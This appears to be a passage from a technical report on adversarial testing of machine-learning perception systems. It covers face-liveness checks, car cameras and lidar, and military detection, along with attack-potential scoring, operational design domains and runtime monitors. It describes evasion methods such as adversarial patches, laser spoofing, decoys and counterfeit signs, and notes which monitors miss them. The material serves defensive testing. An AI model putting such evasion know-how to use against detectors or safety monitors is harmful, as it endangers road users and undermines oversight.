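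The average is also easy to manipulate. If the vendor added ten crude species that the system always rejected, the average would fall from 12.3% to 2.8%, even though the product would be no safer against masks. The standard therefore requires a rate for each species and uses the highest rate among species that need a comparable level of effort.

The rate for genuine users is needed too, since a system that rejected everyone would have a perfect score against attacks. In this invented example, the operator can choose between two settings:

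| Setting | Printed photos accepted | Replayed videos accepted | Silicone masks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% | 5% | 30% | 1% |
| Strict | 0% | 1% | 12% | 6% |

The strict setting reduces the worst attack rate by more than half, but rejects 600 of every 10,000 genuine users instead of 100. The bank has to decide whether it can help the extra 500 in another way, such as a video call with an employee, whom an attacker may also try to deceive.

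Even if no attack succeeds in testing, the true acceptance rate may be above zero. If it were 3%, testers would still see no successes in 100 independent attempts about 5% of the time. They would need about 300 attempts without a success to rule out a rate of 1% with similar confidence. A hundred attempts with one mask are not independent evidence about silicone masks in general.

An attacker who passes the liveness check may still fail, because the face must also match the account holder's. If the check accepts 30% of masks and the matcher accepts half of those, 15% of attempts succeed. The standard has a separate measure for the complete system, which includes both the liveness check and the matcher. A banned visitor, by contrast, succeeds by passing as live and not matching any listed face.

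Testers in other fields can adopt this method. For a claims system, they could treat edited photographs, fully generated ones, reused internet pictures and photographed screens as separate species. For a car, the species might be covered signs, projected pedestrians and printed patches, and unnecessary braking in ordinary traffic would be the error equivalent to rejecting genuine users.

Content filters need the same testing. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll" who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social media service. Checking liveness and provenance doesn't help, because a real photograph with a valid signature may still break the service's rules. The attacker can alter the picture in obvious ways, as with spam and pirated streams. A tester could group these changes by method, such as collages, heavy cropping and photographs of screens, and report how many harmless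 posts the filter blocks.

The choice of attack instrument species limits what any such test can establish. ISO/IEC 30107 covers attacks presented to the sensor, so a good result does not show that a system can resist the Shanghai group's injected videos. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks.

Even within the standard's scope, the test covers only species that somebody has built, so a new material or a more skilled mask maker may exceed the highest measured rate. Testers can reserve part of their budget for a red team that invents new fakes, and add each one that succeeds to the list for the next release.

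## Ranking attacks by cost, likelihood and harm

A tester who lists every attack that could reach a system will usually have too many to run. Biometric testers, who have a similar problem, compare only fakes that take similar effort. Road-vehicle security has a more detailed measure of effort, *attack potential*, which is a rating of the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires.

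### Scoring effort and harm

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, lets companies rate an attack's feasibility by adding up scores for these five factors. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains that the standard's scores are only examples, taken from ISO/IEC 18045, an older standard for evaluating IT security. The first four rows below use the values in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), and the last row uses the customary values for equipment.

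| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Time to find a weakness, then prepare and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

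A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If an attack has several steps, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates each factor at the hardest level that any step requires, so an attack with one step that needs an expert is rated as needing an expert.

Testers should report the scale they used, because published versions differ. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while the table above gives 17, a difference wider than the medium band.

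Feasibility then has to be combined with harm, which the standard rates as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues did this for published attacks on car cameras in a 2024 survey, the third in this report titled *SoK*. If I is the impact and F the feasibility, each numbered from 1 to 4, the risk is

$$R = \max\left(\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{5\,I\,F}{16}\right),\ 1\right)$$

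The survey's printed formula multiplies by five after rounding, which could produce only 1 or 5, so the version above multiplies before rounding. With halves rounded up, its results match risk values given in other papers. For example, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* gives a risk of 4 for high feasibility and major impact, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives 3 for low feasibility and the gravest impact.

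### Three attacks on one junction

This example uses a crossroads where a stop sign controls the minor road and traffic on the major road moves fast. The car under test has cameras and a lidar but no stored map. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | Removing the sign | Optimised sticker | Laser spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Car fails to stop | Car fails to stop | Car brakes for a vehicle that is not there |
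| Time | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 1 | 14 | 24 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Low |
| Severity | Severe | Severe | Major |
| Risk | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Removing the sign takes a spanner and a few minutes when no one is around. Designing the sticker takes an expert up to a month, with a surrogate model and some information about the car's camera and detector, but an ordinary printer can print it. The laser needs custom-built timing equipment and a clear line to a moving car. Missing the sign could put the car in front of a lorry, whereas needless braking is more likely to cause a collision from behind. If the attacker could use the same laser equipment to hide a crossing lorry, the severity rating would rise to "severe" and the risk rating to 3.

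These rankings are sensitive to small changes. The sticker's total is at the edge of its band, so one point less would make its risk as high as that of removing the sign. If someone published code that let a proficient person finish in a week, the sticker's total would fall from 14 to 8. If the work took two months instead of one, the total would rise to 27 and the feasibility would be very low. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* estimates that the state of expert knowledge alone can change the scores for time and expertise by up to 16 points.

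*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) compares two attackers who can already falsify one data channel in a vehicle and want to avoid triggering its alarms. The first is an expert who needs confidential design data and up to a month. The second records normal traffic and fits a simple statistical model to it, which takes a proficient person no more than a week and requires no inside knowledge. The second attack scores 13 points lower, so it is rated two feasibility bands higher, and its impact is the same.

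Attack potential measures the effort an attack takes, but not whether anyone wants to carry it out. A vandal might remove a stop sign for fun, while someone with an expert's skills and a custom-built laser would probably want to do more than make a vehicle stop suddenly. The tester has to judge motive separately, using the threat model.

Kühr and colleagues rated the risk of 35 camera attacks, and the ratings depended heavily on the factors chosen. They rated four of the six attacks that used stickers, printed images or physical objects as low risk despite major or severe impacts, mainly because the attacker needed full knowledge of the model. They rated five attacks with lamps, lasers or projectors as high risk because these needed no such knowledge. Two of the five required only standard equipment and little expertise.

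Kühr and colleagues score opportunity by the distance between the attacker's equipment and the car. This doesn't distinguish a sticker left up for weeks from a lamp that someone has to hold. They also rated attacks from published research, so their list doesn't include removing a sign. A tester who took attacks only from the literature would miss the highest risk in the junction example.

### RAND's test of hiding from AI

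In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether such attacks would be practical in war. In their scenario, the US Department of Defense ("Blue") is searching for a valuable object belonging to an enemy ("Red"). Blue has aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. People can examine only a small part of the data, so AI systems screen it. A fusion step then combines the detections, and people check the positive results.

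Red can hide the object or distract Blue with decoys, but the study covers only hiding. It also assumes that Red acts through the physical world, because an intruder inside Blue's network could do more destructive things than alter a few pixels.

The first experiment measured how much Red gains from knowing Blue's model. The researchers trained a small neural network to sort 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes, which it did with 73% accuracy, and then attacked it with small perturbations. When Red didn't have Blue's model, it trained a surrogate and relied on perturbations designed against the surrogate also working on Blue's model.

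| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's weights | 8 |
| Training data and architecture | 10 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| Architecture only | 15 |
| None of these | 18 |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker made Blue's model nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues say in a note that revealing such details gave Red only a minor advantage, although their main findings cite "high knowledge requirements" as a reason attacks are difficult. The experiment fits the note better. Red still had to collect data and train a surrogate model, and it could change every pixel, which is rarely possible outside a computer.

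If the result held for real products, attack-potential scoring would overstate the value of secrecy, since it adds as many as 11 points when an attack requires strictly confidential knowledge. But the network and images were very simple, and the researchers expect results to vary from case to case.

They also tested a defence in which Blue keeps spare models and switches to one if Red steals the model in use. Each model had to learn from a separate part of the data, which made it weaker. Models trained on a third of the data scored 10–12% against the least informed attacker, while a single model trained on all of it scored 18%.

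### Printed patches seen from a drone

For the camera trials, the researchers drove a Jeep through foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. Red had complete knowledge of the three detectors. When the researchers added patches digitally to the detectors' own data sets, detection rates fell to nearly zero.

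The printed patches disrupted detection only below about 100 feet (30 metres). Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic military distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding a moving vehicle this way. They suggest that Blue analyse each image at several scales, so that a patch designed for one scale fails at the others.

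The baseline was weak in these trials. None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, two had not been designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. The 100-foot limit applies to these patches and this camera, and we can infer little from it about a stop sign, which a car's camera sees from 20 metres away.

The study also calculates that a patch that hides the vehicle in 99% of video frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This calculation assumes that errors are independent between frames, as does the simulation of printed stop signs by Wang and colleagues. A patch seen from a steady angle might hide the vehicle for many frames in a row.

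### Radar, voices and fusion

A corner reflector is a cheap three-sided object that sends radar waves back towards their source, so it appears as a bright spot in radar images. Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors one foot wide on top of vehicles in these images. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects correctly, fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors at random positions had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back up to 56. A bright spot can also draw attention to the vehicle Red wants to hide. A larger reflector might conceal a vehicle completely, but the team did not test one.

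Red could also transmit false radar signals. The researchers left these to a specialist study, noting that if such signals can deceive people as well as software, Red has no reason to design an attack for the AI alone.

In the communications experiment, software had to identify speakers from recordings in Mandarin. The table shows its average accuracy.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly (%) |
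|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Lower volume | 75 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimised and barely audible change | 70 |
| Added static | 56 |
| Lower sampling rate | 32 |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10% made the software much less accurate, though listeners could not hear the difference. This is the study's clearest evidence that simple methods can beat sophisticated ones, but the comparison is not quite fair. The Carlini-Wagner attack was designed to make software transcribe the wrong words, and it did so every time in the team's own digital test. When the researchers sent recordings by radio, the software could not transcribe even the unaltered ones, so that trial revealed little about the attack.

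The researchers recommend combining sensors, because a printed patch that fools a camera would not affect radar or intercepted signals. They did not test an attack against all three together. Instead, they examined the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her previous positions each time. They say two of the three sensor types failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. They recommend a fusion system that keeps an object's history when its label changes.

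Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that ordinary methods can be cheaper, more practical and often more effective. The voice experiment supports this conclusion most directly. The drone trials show that patches are hard to use from the air, but did not compare patches with a tarpaulin or camouflage net. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked.

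### Decoys and camouflage

Decoys may be more useful to Red than the study's conclusion suggests, because they take up the time of the people who check detections. Suppose Blue's staff can check 100 detections a day, and the system normally reports ten real objects and 40 false ones. If Red sets out 450 convincing decoys, the staff can check only a fifth of the 500 detections, so each real object has a 20% chance of being checked that day. Red needs to know only what the real object looks like from above, and nothing about Blue's model. However, the RAND researchers point out that Blue can use every decoy it identifies as an example for retraining.

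Armies already use both methods. In 2022, Ukrainian forces set out wooden replicas of American rocket launchers, which drew Russian cruise missiles. The replicas had to deceive people watching drone video, and they could also deceive an automated detector trained on pictures of launchers. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Her remark makes the method plausible but does not establish how often it works.

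A tester can try camouflage by covering a real object with everyday materials in several arrangements. A test of decoys should measure both how many the software accepts and how much time reviewers spend on them.

### What recorded attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for evidence of attackers who use the methods found in research. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients, which show what changes to an input would most increase a model's error.

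The researchers also studied a working detector of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to review. Most of the pages looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small group of the others more closely and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. PromptRiskDB's summary of the case counts 25 uses of a restyled company name, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. Other parts of the detection system still caught the pages.

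This sample could not reveal every kind of attack because it included only pages that made the detector uncertain. It left out any page that the detector confidently accepted, which would include an attacker's well-optimised page.

The researchers also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last. The team that submitted first used 608 queries and came third. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the winner's low query count did not reflect how long the work took. Of 88 relevant papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a monetary cost for an attack or defence, and none included human effort. A tester who bases attack-potential scores on such papers will usually have to guess the time and expertise required.

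Apruzzese and colleagues titled their paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", but at the end of their presentation they answer the question of whether real attackers do so with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported giving outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack, while 34.6% gave enough for a black-box one. Most of the black-box attacks compared in the paper needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit. Grosse and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found few incidents partly because few systems are exposed.

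The survey is less informative about cameras in public places. A delivery robot's camera is exposed to anyone who stands in front of it, unlike a query service, which a company can close to strangers. Also, only about 9% of respondents worked for car makers or their suppliers.

### Why few incidents may not mean few attacks

An attack enters a public database only if the victim notices it, identifies the cause and reports it. Suppose victims notice a fifth of attacks, identify the cause of half of those, and report a tenth of the ones whose cause they identify. The database would then contain one attack in 100. After 50 attacks, there would be about a 60% chance that it contained none of them.

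The RAND researchers acknowledge that hiding attacks are especially easy to overlook, because a successful one produces no detection to investigate. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they would be to notice an attack, but could not use the answers, which clustered around the middle of the scale. They also cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion attacks, so some cases exist outside the database. Many companies may not be looking for attacks at all. Raff and colleagues cite a study of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to making models more robust.

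Some gradient attacks are also practical. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the model that Gmail used to identify file types and send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file could make the model misidentify it in 90% of cases, so that the wrong scanner examined it. Google had published the same model as open-source software, which gave the researchers white-box access and meant that the attack scored zero for knowledge in an attack-potential rating.

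Google has since deployed a defended version, and an attacker with ample resources needs 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues worked with Google's permission, so their result shows what a capable attacker could have done but is not evidence that a criminal did it.

Recent papers on the other side add little new evidence about attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for its claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that conventional cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones. They assume the attacker already has access to the system, which is usually the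 hard part for an outsider.

With AI tools, attacks could require less skill than older estimates suggest. The evidence is strongest for forged records, since the landscaper in Singapore needed only a consumer app to forge evidence of a crocodile. For signs and web pages, language models wrote and revised the attacks in CHAI and the pop-up tests, a task that would otherwise need a patient person. This suggests that less skilled attackers could do the same, but neither experiment measured how well they would do. Lasers and radar transmitters still require equipment and careful aiming, so a chatbot would probably lower their skill scores less.

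### How frequency affects the choice of defence

Uncertainty about the number of attacks matters when a defence makes a system worse at its ordinary work. Goodfellow's rule for choosing between models counted every error equally. Raff and colleagues allow errors under attack to cost more. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Solving their cost balance for z shows that the robust model is worth using if

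$$z < \frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}$$

If every attack defeats the ordinary model, and a robust model makes errors at the same rate with or without an attack, the robust model can be the better choice despite being less accurate on normal inputs. When the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors do equal harm, the robust model can be up to 0.95 percentage points less accurate before it does more harm overall. If attacks are 100 times rarer but each successful one does 100 times as much harm, the limit is almost the same, at 0.94 points. An organisation that has seen no attacks therefore can't ignore them if a single success could kill someone.

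The formula leaves out the computing needed for training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to more than 1,000 times as much for a robust model. Bolting stop signs more firmly requires no extra training and doesn't reduce accuracy, so a city can justify it without a precise estimate of p.

### Choosing which attacks to run

For each of the attacker's goals, a tester can start with the cheapest method and add a more expensive one only if it gives the attacker an extra advantage. At the junction, the tester would first remove the sign. An optimised sticker is also worth testing because it may go unnoticed for longer. A cardboard figure at the kerb might make the car brake, as laser spoofing can, and is cheaper. But the laser leaves nothing behind for investigators, so it is still worth testing if the threat model includes an attacker who wants to avoid being traced.

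Attacks that are hard to carry out but would cause severe harm should get a fixed share of the testing budget, because a new publication can make them feasible before the next round of tests. Each score needs a date and a reason, such as "no public code for this detector". If someone publishes the code, or the company releases the model as open source, the tester can find and revise every score that relied on that reason.

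## Building attackers into the operational design domain

After choosing the attacks, a tester has to decide what conditions to run them in. A pattern that fails at noon may work at dusk, and a laser that stays on target on an empty road may drift off it in traffic. Engineers already formally list the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in, called its operational design domain (ODD), but the list usually leaves out attackers.

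### What an ODD contains

The international standard for writing ODDs is ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). It applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves under some conditions but not all. ISO sorts the conditions into three groups:

- *Scenery elements* have a fixed location, such as roads, junctions, lane markings, signs and traffic lights.
- *Environmental conditions* include weather, particles in the air, light and data connections.
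- *Dynamic elements* move, and include other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each group has finer subdivisions. If a manufacturer lists a broad attribute such as rainfall, the ODD includes every kind of rainfall, so a manufacturer whose car can handle only light rain has to state a limit, such as 2.5 millimetres an hour. Attributes can also depend on one another. In one of the standard's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

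ISO distinguishes the ODD, which describes the product, from the *target operational domain*, which is the set of real conditions in the place where the vehicle will work. If a city has snow and vandals, its target operational domain includes both, even if a manufacturer excludes them from the ODD. The *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives these ideas a mathematical form. If a domain has n attributes, a situation is a list of n values:

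$$s = (s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$$

For example, the list s might be (crossroads, dusk, rain, heavy traffic). An operational domain is a set of such lists, and the ODD contains those the system is designed to handle.

### Why a list of conditions leaves out intent

How often an attack occurs depends partly on the system's weaknesses, which a table of weather frequencies cannot represent. Fog is equally common at a junction whether or not a car's detector handles it well. But an attacker who learns that the car misreads patterned signs in fog can wait for a foggy evening and choose a junction with fast cross traffic. If the manufacturer fixes the fault, the attacker can switch to another method.

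Broader lists of conditions have the same gap. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a taxonomy that Mendiboure and colleagues created after comparing several others. Its six categories include digital infrastructure and the vehicle's own capabilities, but none specifically covers attackers.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, define *novelty* data as data that falls inside an ODD as written but would fall outside it if the ODD had at least one more parameter. Suppose an ODD specifies a dry crossroads in daylight with light traffic. If someone aims a spoofing laser at the car's lidar there, the situation still matches every entry in the ODD, so it counts as ordinary in the test plan.

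Deriving the ODD from recorded data does not solve this problem. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, score how close a new situation x is to each of N recorded situations. They combine the scores into

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

α_i(x) is a score from 0 to 1 for how close the new situation x is to recorded situation i, and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all N recorded situations. The new situation is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. If two recorded situations give scores of 0.5 and 0.6 and the rest give zero, α(x) is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the new situation is inside the ODD when ζ is 0.7. But if x includes only light, rain and speed, a counterfeit sign at the junction doesn't change x or its score.

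How a company writes its ODD can also affect whether an unlisted attack counts as inside it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, an industry format: restrictive, which excludes anything not listed, and permissive, which includes it. A company can choose the mode separately for each attribute. ISO also states that an ODD that names a zone, such as a mapped district, includes everything in that zone except what it explicitly excludes.

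A robotaxi company that defines its ODD as a district therefore arguably includes attacks by vandals in that district. If the company uses restrictive mode, its ODD excludes every unlisted attack, possibly without anyone having considered it. A tester should ask which mode applies to signs, other road users and signals that reach the sensors.

### Between safety rules and cybersecurity rules

Car makers usually divide risks between a safety team and a cybersecurity team, and the standards encourage this. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when its software misinterprets a scene. It includes the vehicle's surroundings, such as roadside infrastructure and electromagnetic interference, and foreseeable misuse by other road users.

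The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A newer ISO work item, apparently for the next edition, keeps both exclusions.

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2021), the cybersecurity standard, applies to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. A stop sign is none of these, but the camera that reads it is. Many attacks through the surroundings could therefore belong to either team:

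| Hostile change | Reason to treat it as safety | Reason to treat it as cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes a stop sign | Roadside infrastructure is in scope | Weak, since nobody attacks the electronics |
| Someone sticks a designed pattern on a sign | The pattern exposes a weakness in perception | The attacker exploits that weakness deliberately |
| Someone spoofs a lidar | Interference from the surroundings is in scope | A false signal enters through a vehicle component |
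| Someone places boxes that make a car stop | Other road users can foreseeably misuse the car's caution | The attacker exploits a flaw in the planning software |

Researchers also classify these attacks differently. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) treats an adversarial patch near a stop sign as a *triggering condition*, the ISO 21448 term for a circumstance that activates a weakness. Kühr and colleagues rated similar attacks using the cybersecurity standard's approach. Both choices are reasonable, but an attack can go untested if the safety team excludes it because it is deliberate and the cybersecurity team excludes it because nobody touched the car.

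It is similarly unclear which attacks the law covers. UN Regulation 155, which governs cybersecurity in vehicle approval, defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes false satellite-positioning messages and manipulated sensor readings, so it covers some kinds of spoofing, but a missing sign fits the definition much less easily.

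Article 15 of the EU AI Act more directly requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, including through inputs designed to make a model err. A printed pattern is such an input, but a counterfeit sign may not be, because the model reads it correctly. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, though EU authorities must take such requirements into account when they write vehicle approval rules. The Act's high-risk category for biometrics excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a bank's face check.

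Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. But she notes that a threat can also count as a type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include it. A company can apply this by starting from a harm and listing all its causes, hostile or not, with one team responsible for each. For example, a pedestrian suffers the same injury whether a vandal or the wind removed the stop sign, so both causes belong on the list.

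### Four ways to represent an attacker

The simplest way to include attacks is to add attributes to the ODD. ISO allows this if the company justifies each addition and specifies an objective way to measure it. Some existing attributes describe the effects of tampering, such as whether lane markings are blurred or absent, and the quality of signs, which a company can define. A tester could add "visible share of the stop sign", with values of 100%, 50% and 0%. Khlaaf goes further by giving a general ODD for AI systems a category for the attack surface, which includes physical surroundings, sensors and input data.

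Describing attacks as added ODD attributes works with tools that engineers already use. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) specifies that a machine-readable ODD should help software generate test cases and check whether a scenario stays within bounds. This approach also tests a covered sign regardless of who covered it. However, a fixed value cannot represent someone who reacts. For example, a high traffic level doesn't describe a driver who follows a robotaxi and blocks each lane change.

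That driver is easier to represent as an agent in a scenario. In ISO's scheme, a scenario takes conditions from the ODD and adds events and behaviour, which may include undesired behaviour. The tester gives the agent a goal, a budget and permitted actions from the threat model. In the lane-change attack that Wan and colleagues simulated, the agent would change speed to stay beside or behind its victim.

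Agents can time their actions and adapt to the car, but the test result then depends on their skill, as it did with KataGo. Two products are therefore hard to compare if they faced different agents. A tester should keep the agent's software and settings, give the agent the same amount of practice against each product, and report that amount.

A third option is to keep a separate list of threats and combine each one with the conditions in the ODD. Security specialists can then add a newly published attack, with its attack-potential rating, without rewriting the ODD. The drawback is the number of scenarios to test. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) notes that a complex ODD can cause a combinatorial explosion of scenarios even before attacks are added. Combining every threat with every condition also produces pointless tests,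 such as a projector attack in full sun, and misses attacks that work only together, such as a printed patch that needs a sound to activate it.

Finally, a manufacturer can declare an attack outside the ODD and promise that the car will detect it and stop safely. For some attacks this is the only honest option, because no car can keep driving normally with all its sensors blinded. ISO already expects vehicles to have fallback manoeuvres for when they leave the ODD.

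But this approach can also hide risk. *Setting AI in context* (2022) notes that nobody can guarantee a system's behaviour outside its ODD to any level of safety. If a vendor excludes covered signs, a car that drives past one has not failed any test inside the ODD, but its passengers are in just as much danger. The exclusion does not change the target operational domain, because the people who cover signs are still there. ISO says that a manufacturer needs measures to reduce the risk when the target operational domain extends beyond the ODD.

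A tester should accept that an attack is outside the operational design domain (ODD) only if the manufacturer states how the car detects the attack, how often detection fails and what the car does next. ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, so an excluded attack still needs to be tested.

Most test plans will need more than one representation. At a junction, a tester can use attributes for covered signs, agents for hostile drivers, and a threat list to keep track of both. Exclusion may suit a blinded camera if the car can measure the loss of its picture. All of these tests come from one set, the operational test domain T:

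$$T = \{(s,a) : s \in D,\; a \in A_B(s)\}$$

D is the target operational domain and s is a situation in it. A_B(s) is the set of actions that an attacker with budget B can take in s, including doing nothing. Because T is defined using D instead of the ODD, a vendor can't remove an attack from the tests by declaring it out of domain.

### Detecting that the car has left its domain

A vehicle has to compare its current conditions with its ODD while it drives to detect when it is leaving the ODD. If it is about to leave, it can ask a human driver to take over, continue in a more limited mode, or start a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling over. ISO requires companies to define the ODD's attributes so that the vehicle can detect whether it is still within the ODD. An ODD that excludes counterfeit signs fails this requirement if the vehicle cannot recognise a counterfeit.

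*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the stated operating conditions hold. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input differs from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the model's internal calculations or its output.

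They built all three for software that finds a runway in pictures taken during landing. The written ODD required clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but the data contained no weather information, so the ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and orientation. When the researchers added fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to the pictures, the position data stayed the same and the monitor could not detect the change. A similar monitor on a car could miss an attack that alters only what the camera records.

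Dario and colleagues' out-of-distribution monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (how varied its pixel values are), and raised an alarm if any of these fell outside the range learned from training pictures. It might detect a camera blinded by a lamp, or a pattern that adds many edges to a sign. It would probably miss a clean counterfeit sign, which looks much like the genuine signs in the training data.

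Dario and colleagues place adversarial attacks among the errors that a model makes on inputs resembling its training data, so the out-of-model-scope monitor has to catch them. But they mean changes that people cannot see, and visible attacks vary more. The table gives a rough expectation for each monitor, assuming that the ODD monitor checks only weather, light, location and basic sensor function.

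| Attack | ODD monitor | Out-of-distribution monitor | Out-of-model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp that blinds the camera | Likely to detect it | Likely to detect it | May detect it |
| Overturned lorry | Unlikely | May detect it | May detect it |
| Printed pattern on a sign | Unlikely | May detect it | May detect it |
| Counterfeit sign | Unlikely without a map check | Unlikely | Unlikely, as the model is right |
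| Boxes beside the lane | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, as the model is right |

A warning also has to come early enough for the car to stop. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, takes one second to recognise an attack, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers about 14 metres before it brakes and 19 metres while braking, so it must begin to recognise the attack at least 33 metres before the stop line. A tester should record whether the warning sounds and how far the car is from the stop line when it does.

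False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it wrongly stops a car at one junction in 1,000, and the car passes 200 junctions a day, it causes a false stop every five days. A fleet of 500 cars would have 100 false stops a day. Dario and colleagues call the proportion of safe inputs that a monitor rejects its *availability cost*, and report it alongside the proportion of dangerous inputs it lets through.

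A minimal risk manoeuvre may also give attackers such as the parcel thieves the stop they want. Continuing in a limited mode may be safer in such cases. For example, a car whose sensors disagree could cross a quiet junction at walking pace instead of waiting for help. Testers should record how often an attacker can trigger the manoeuvre, how long the vehicle stays stopped, and whether it stops somewhere dangerous.

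### Average loss and the worst affordable loss

Ordinary testing estimates the average loss over the domain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[L(s)]$$

Here s is a situation, and P is the probability distribution describing how often each situation occurs. L(s) is the loss, a number measuring the harm the system causes in s. As before, 𝔼 is an average, here over situations drawn from P.

Abrecht and colleagues describe risk in safety engineering as exposure multiplied by severity. In this formula, P gives the exposure and L the severity. They note that machine learning usually weights all examples equally, and that engineers can correct for this by weighting severe cases more heavily or including them more often. This helps with rare accidents, but it still assumes that how often a case occurs doesn't depend on the system's weaknesses.

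If the attacker can choose the most harmful affordable action in each situation, the quantity to estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\Big[\max_{a\in A_B(s)} L(s,a)\Big]$$

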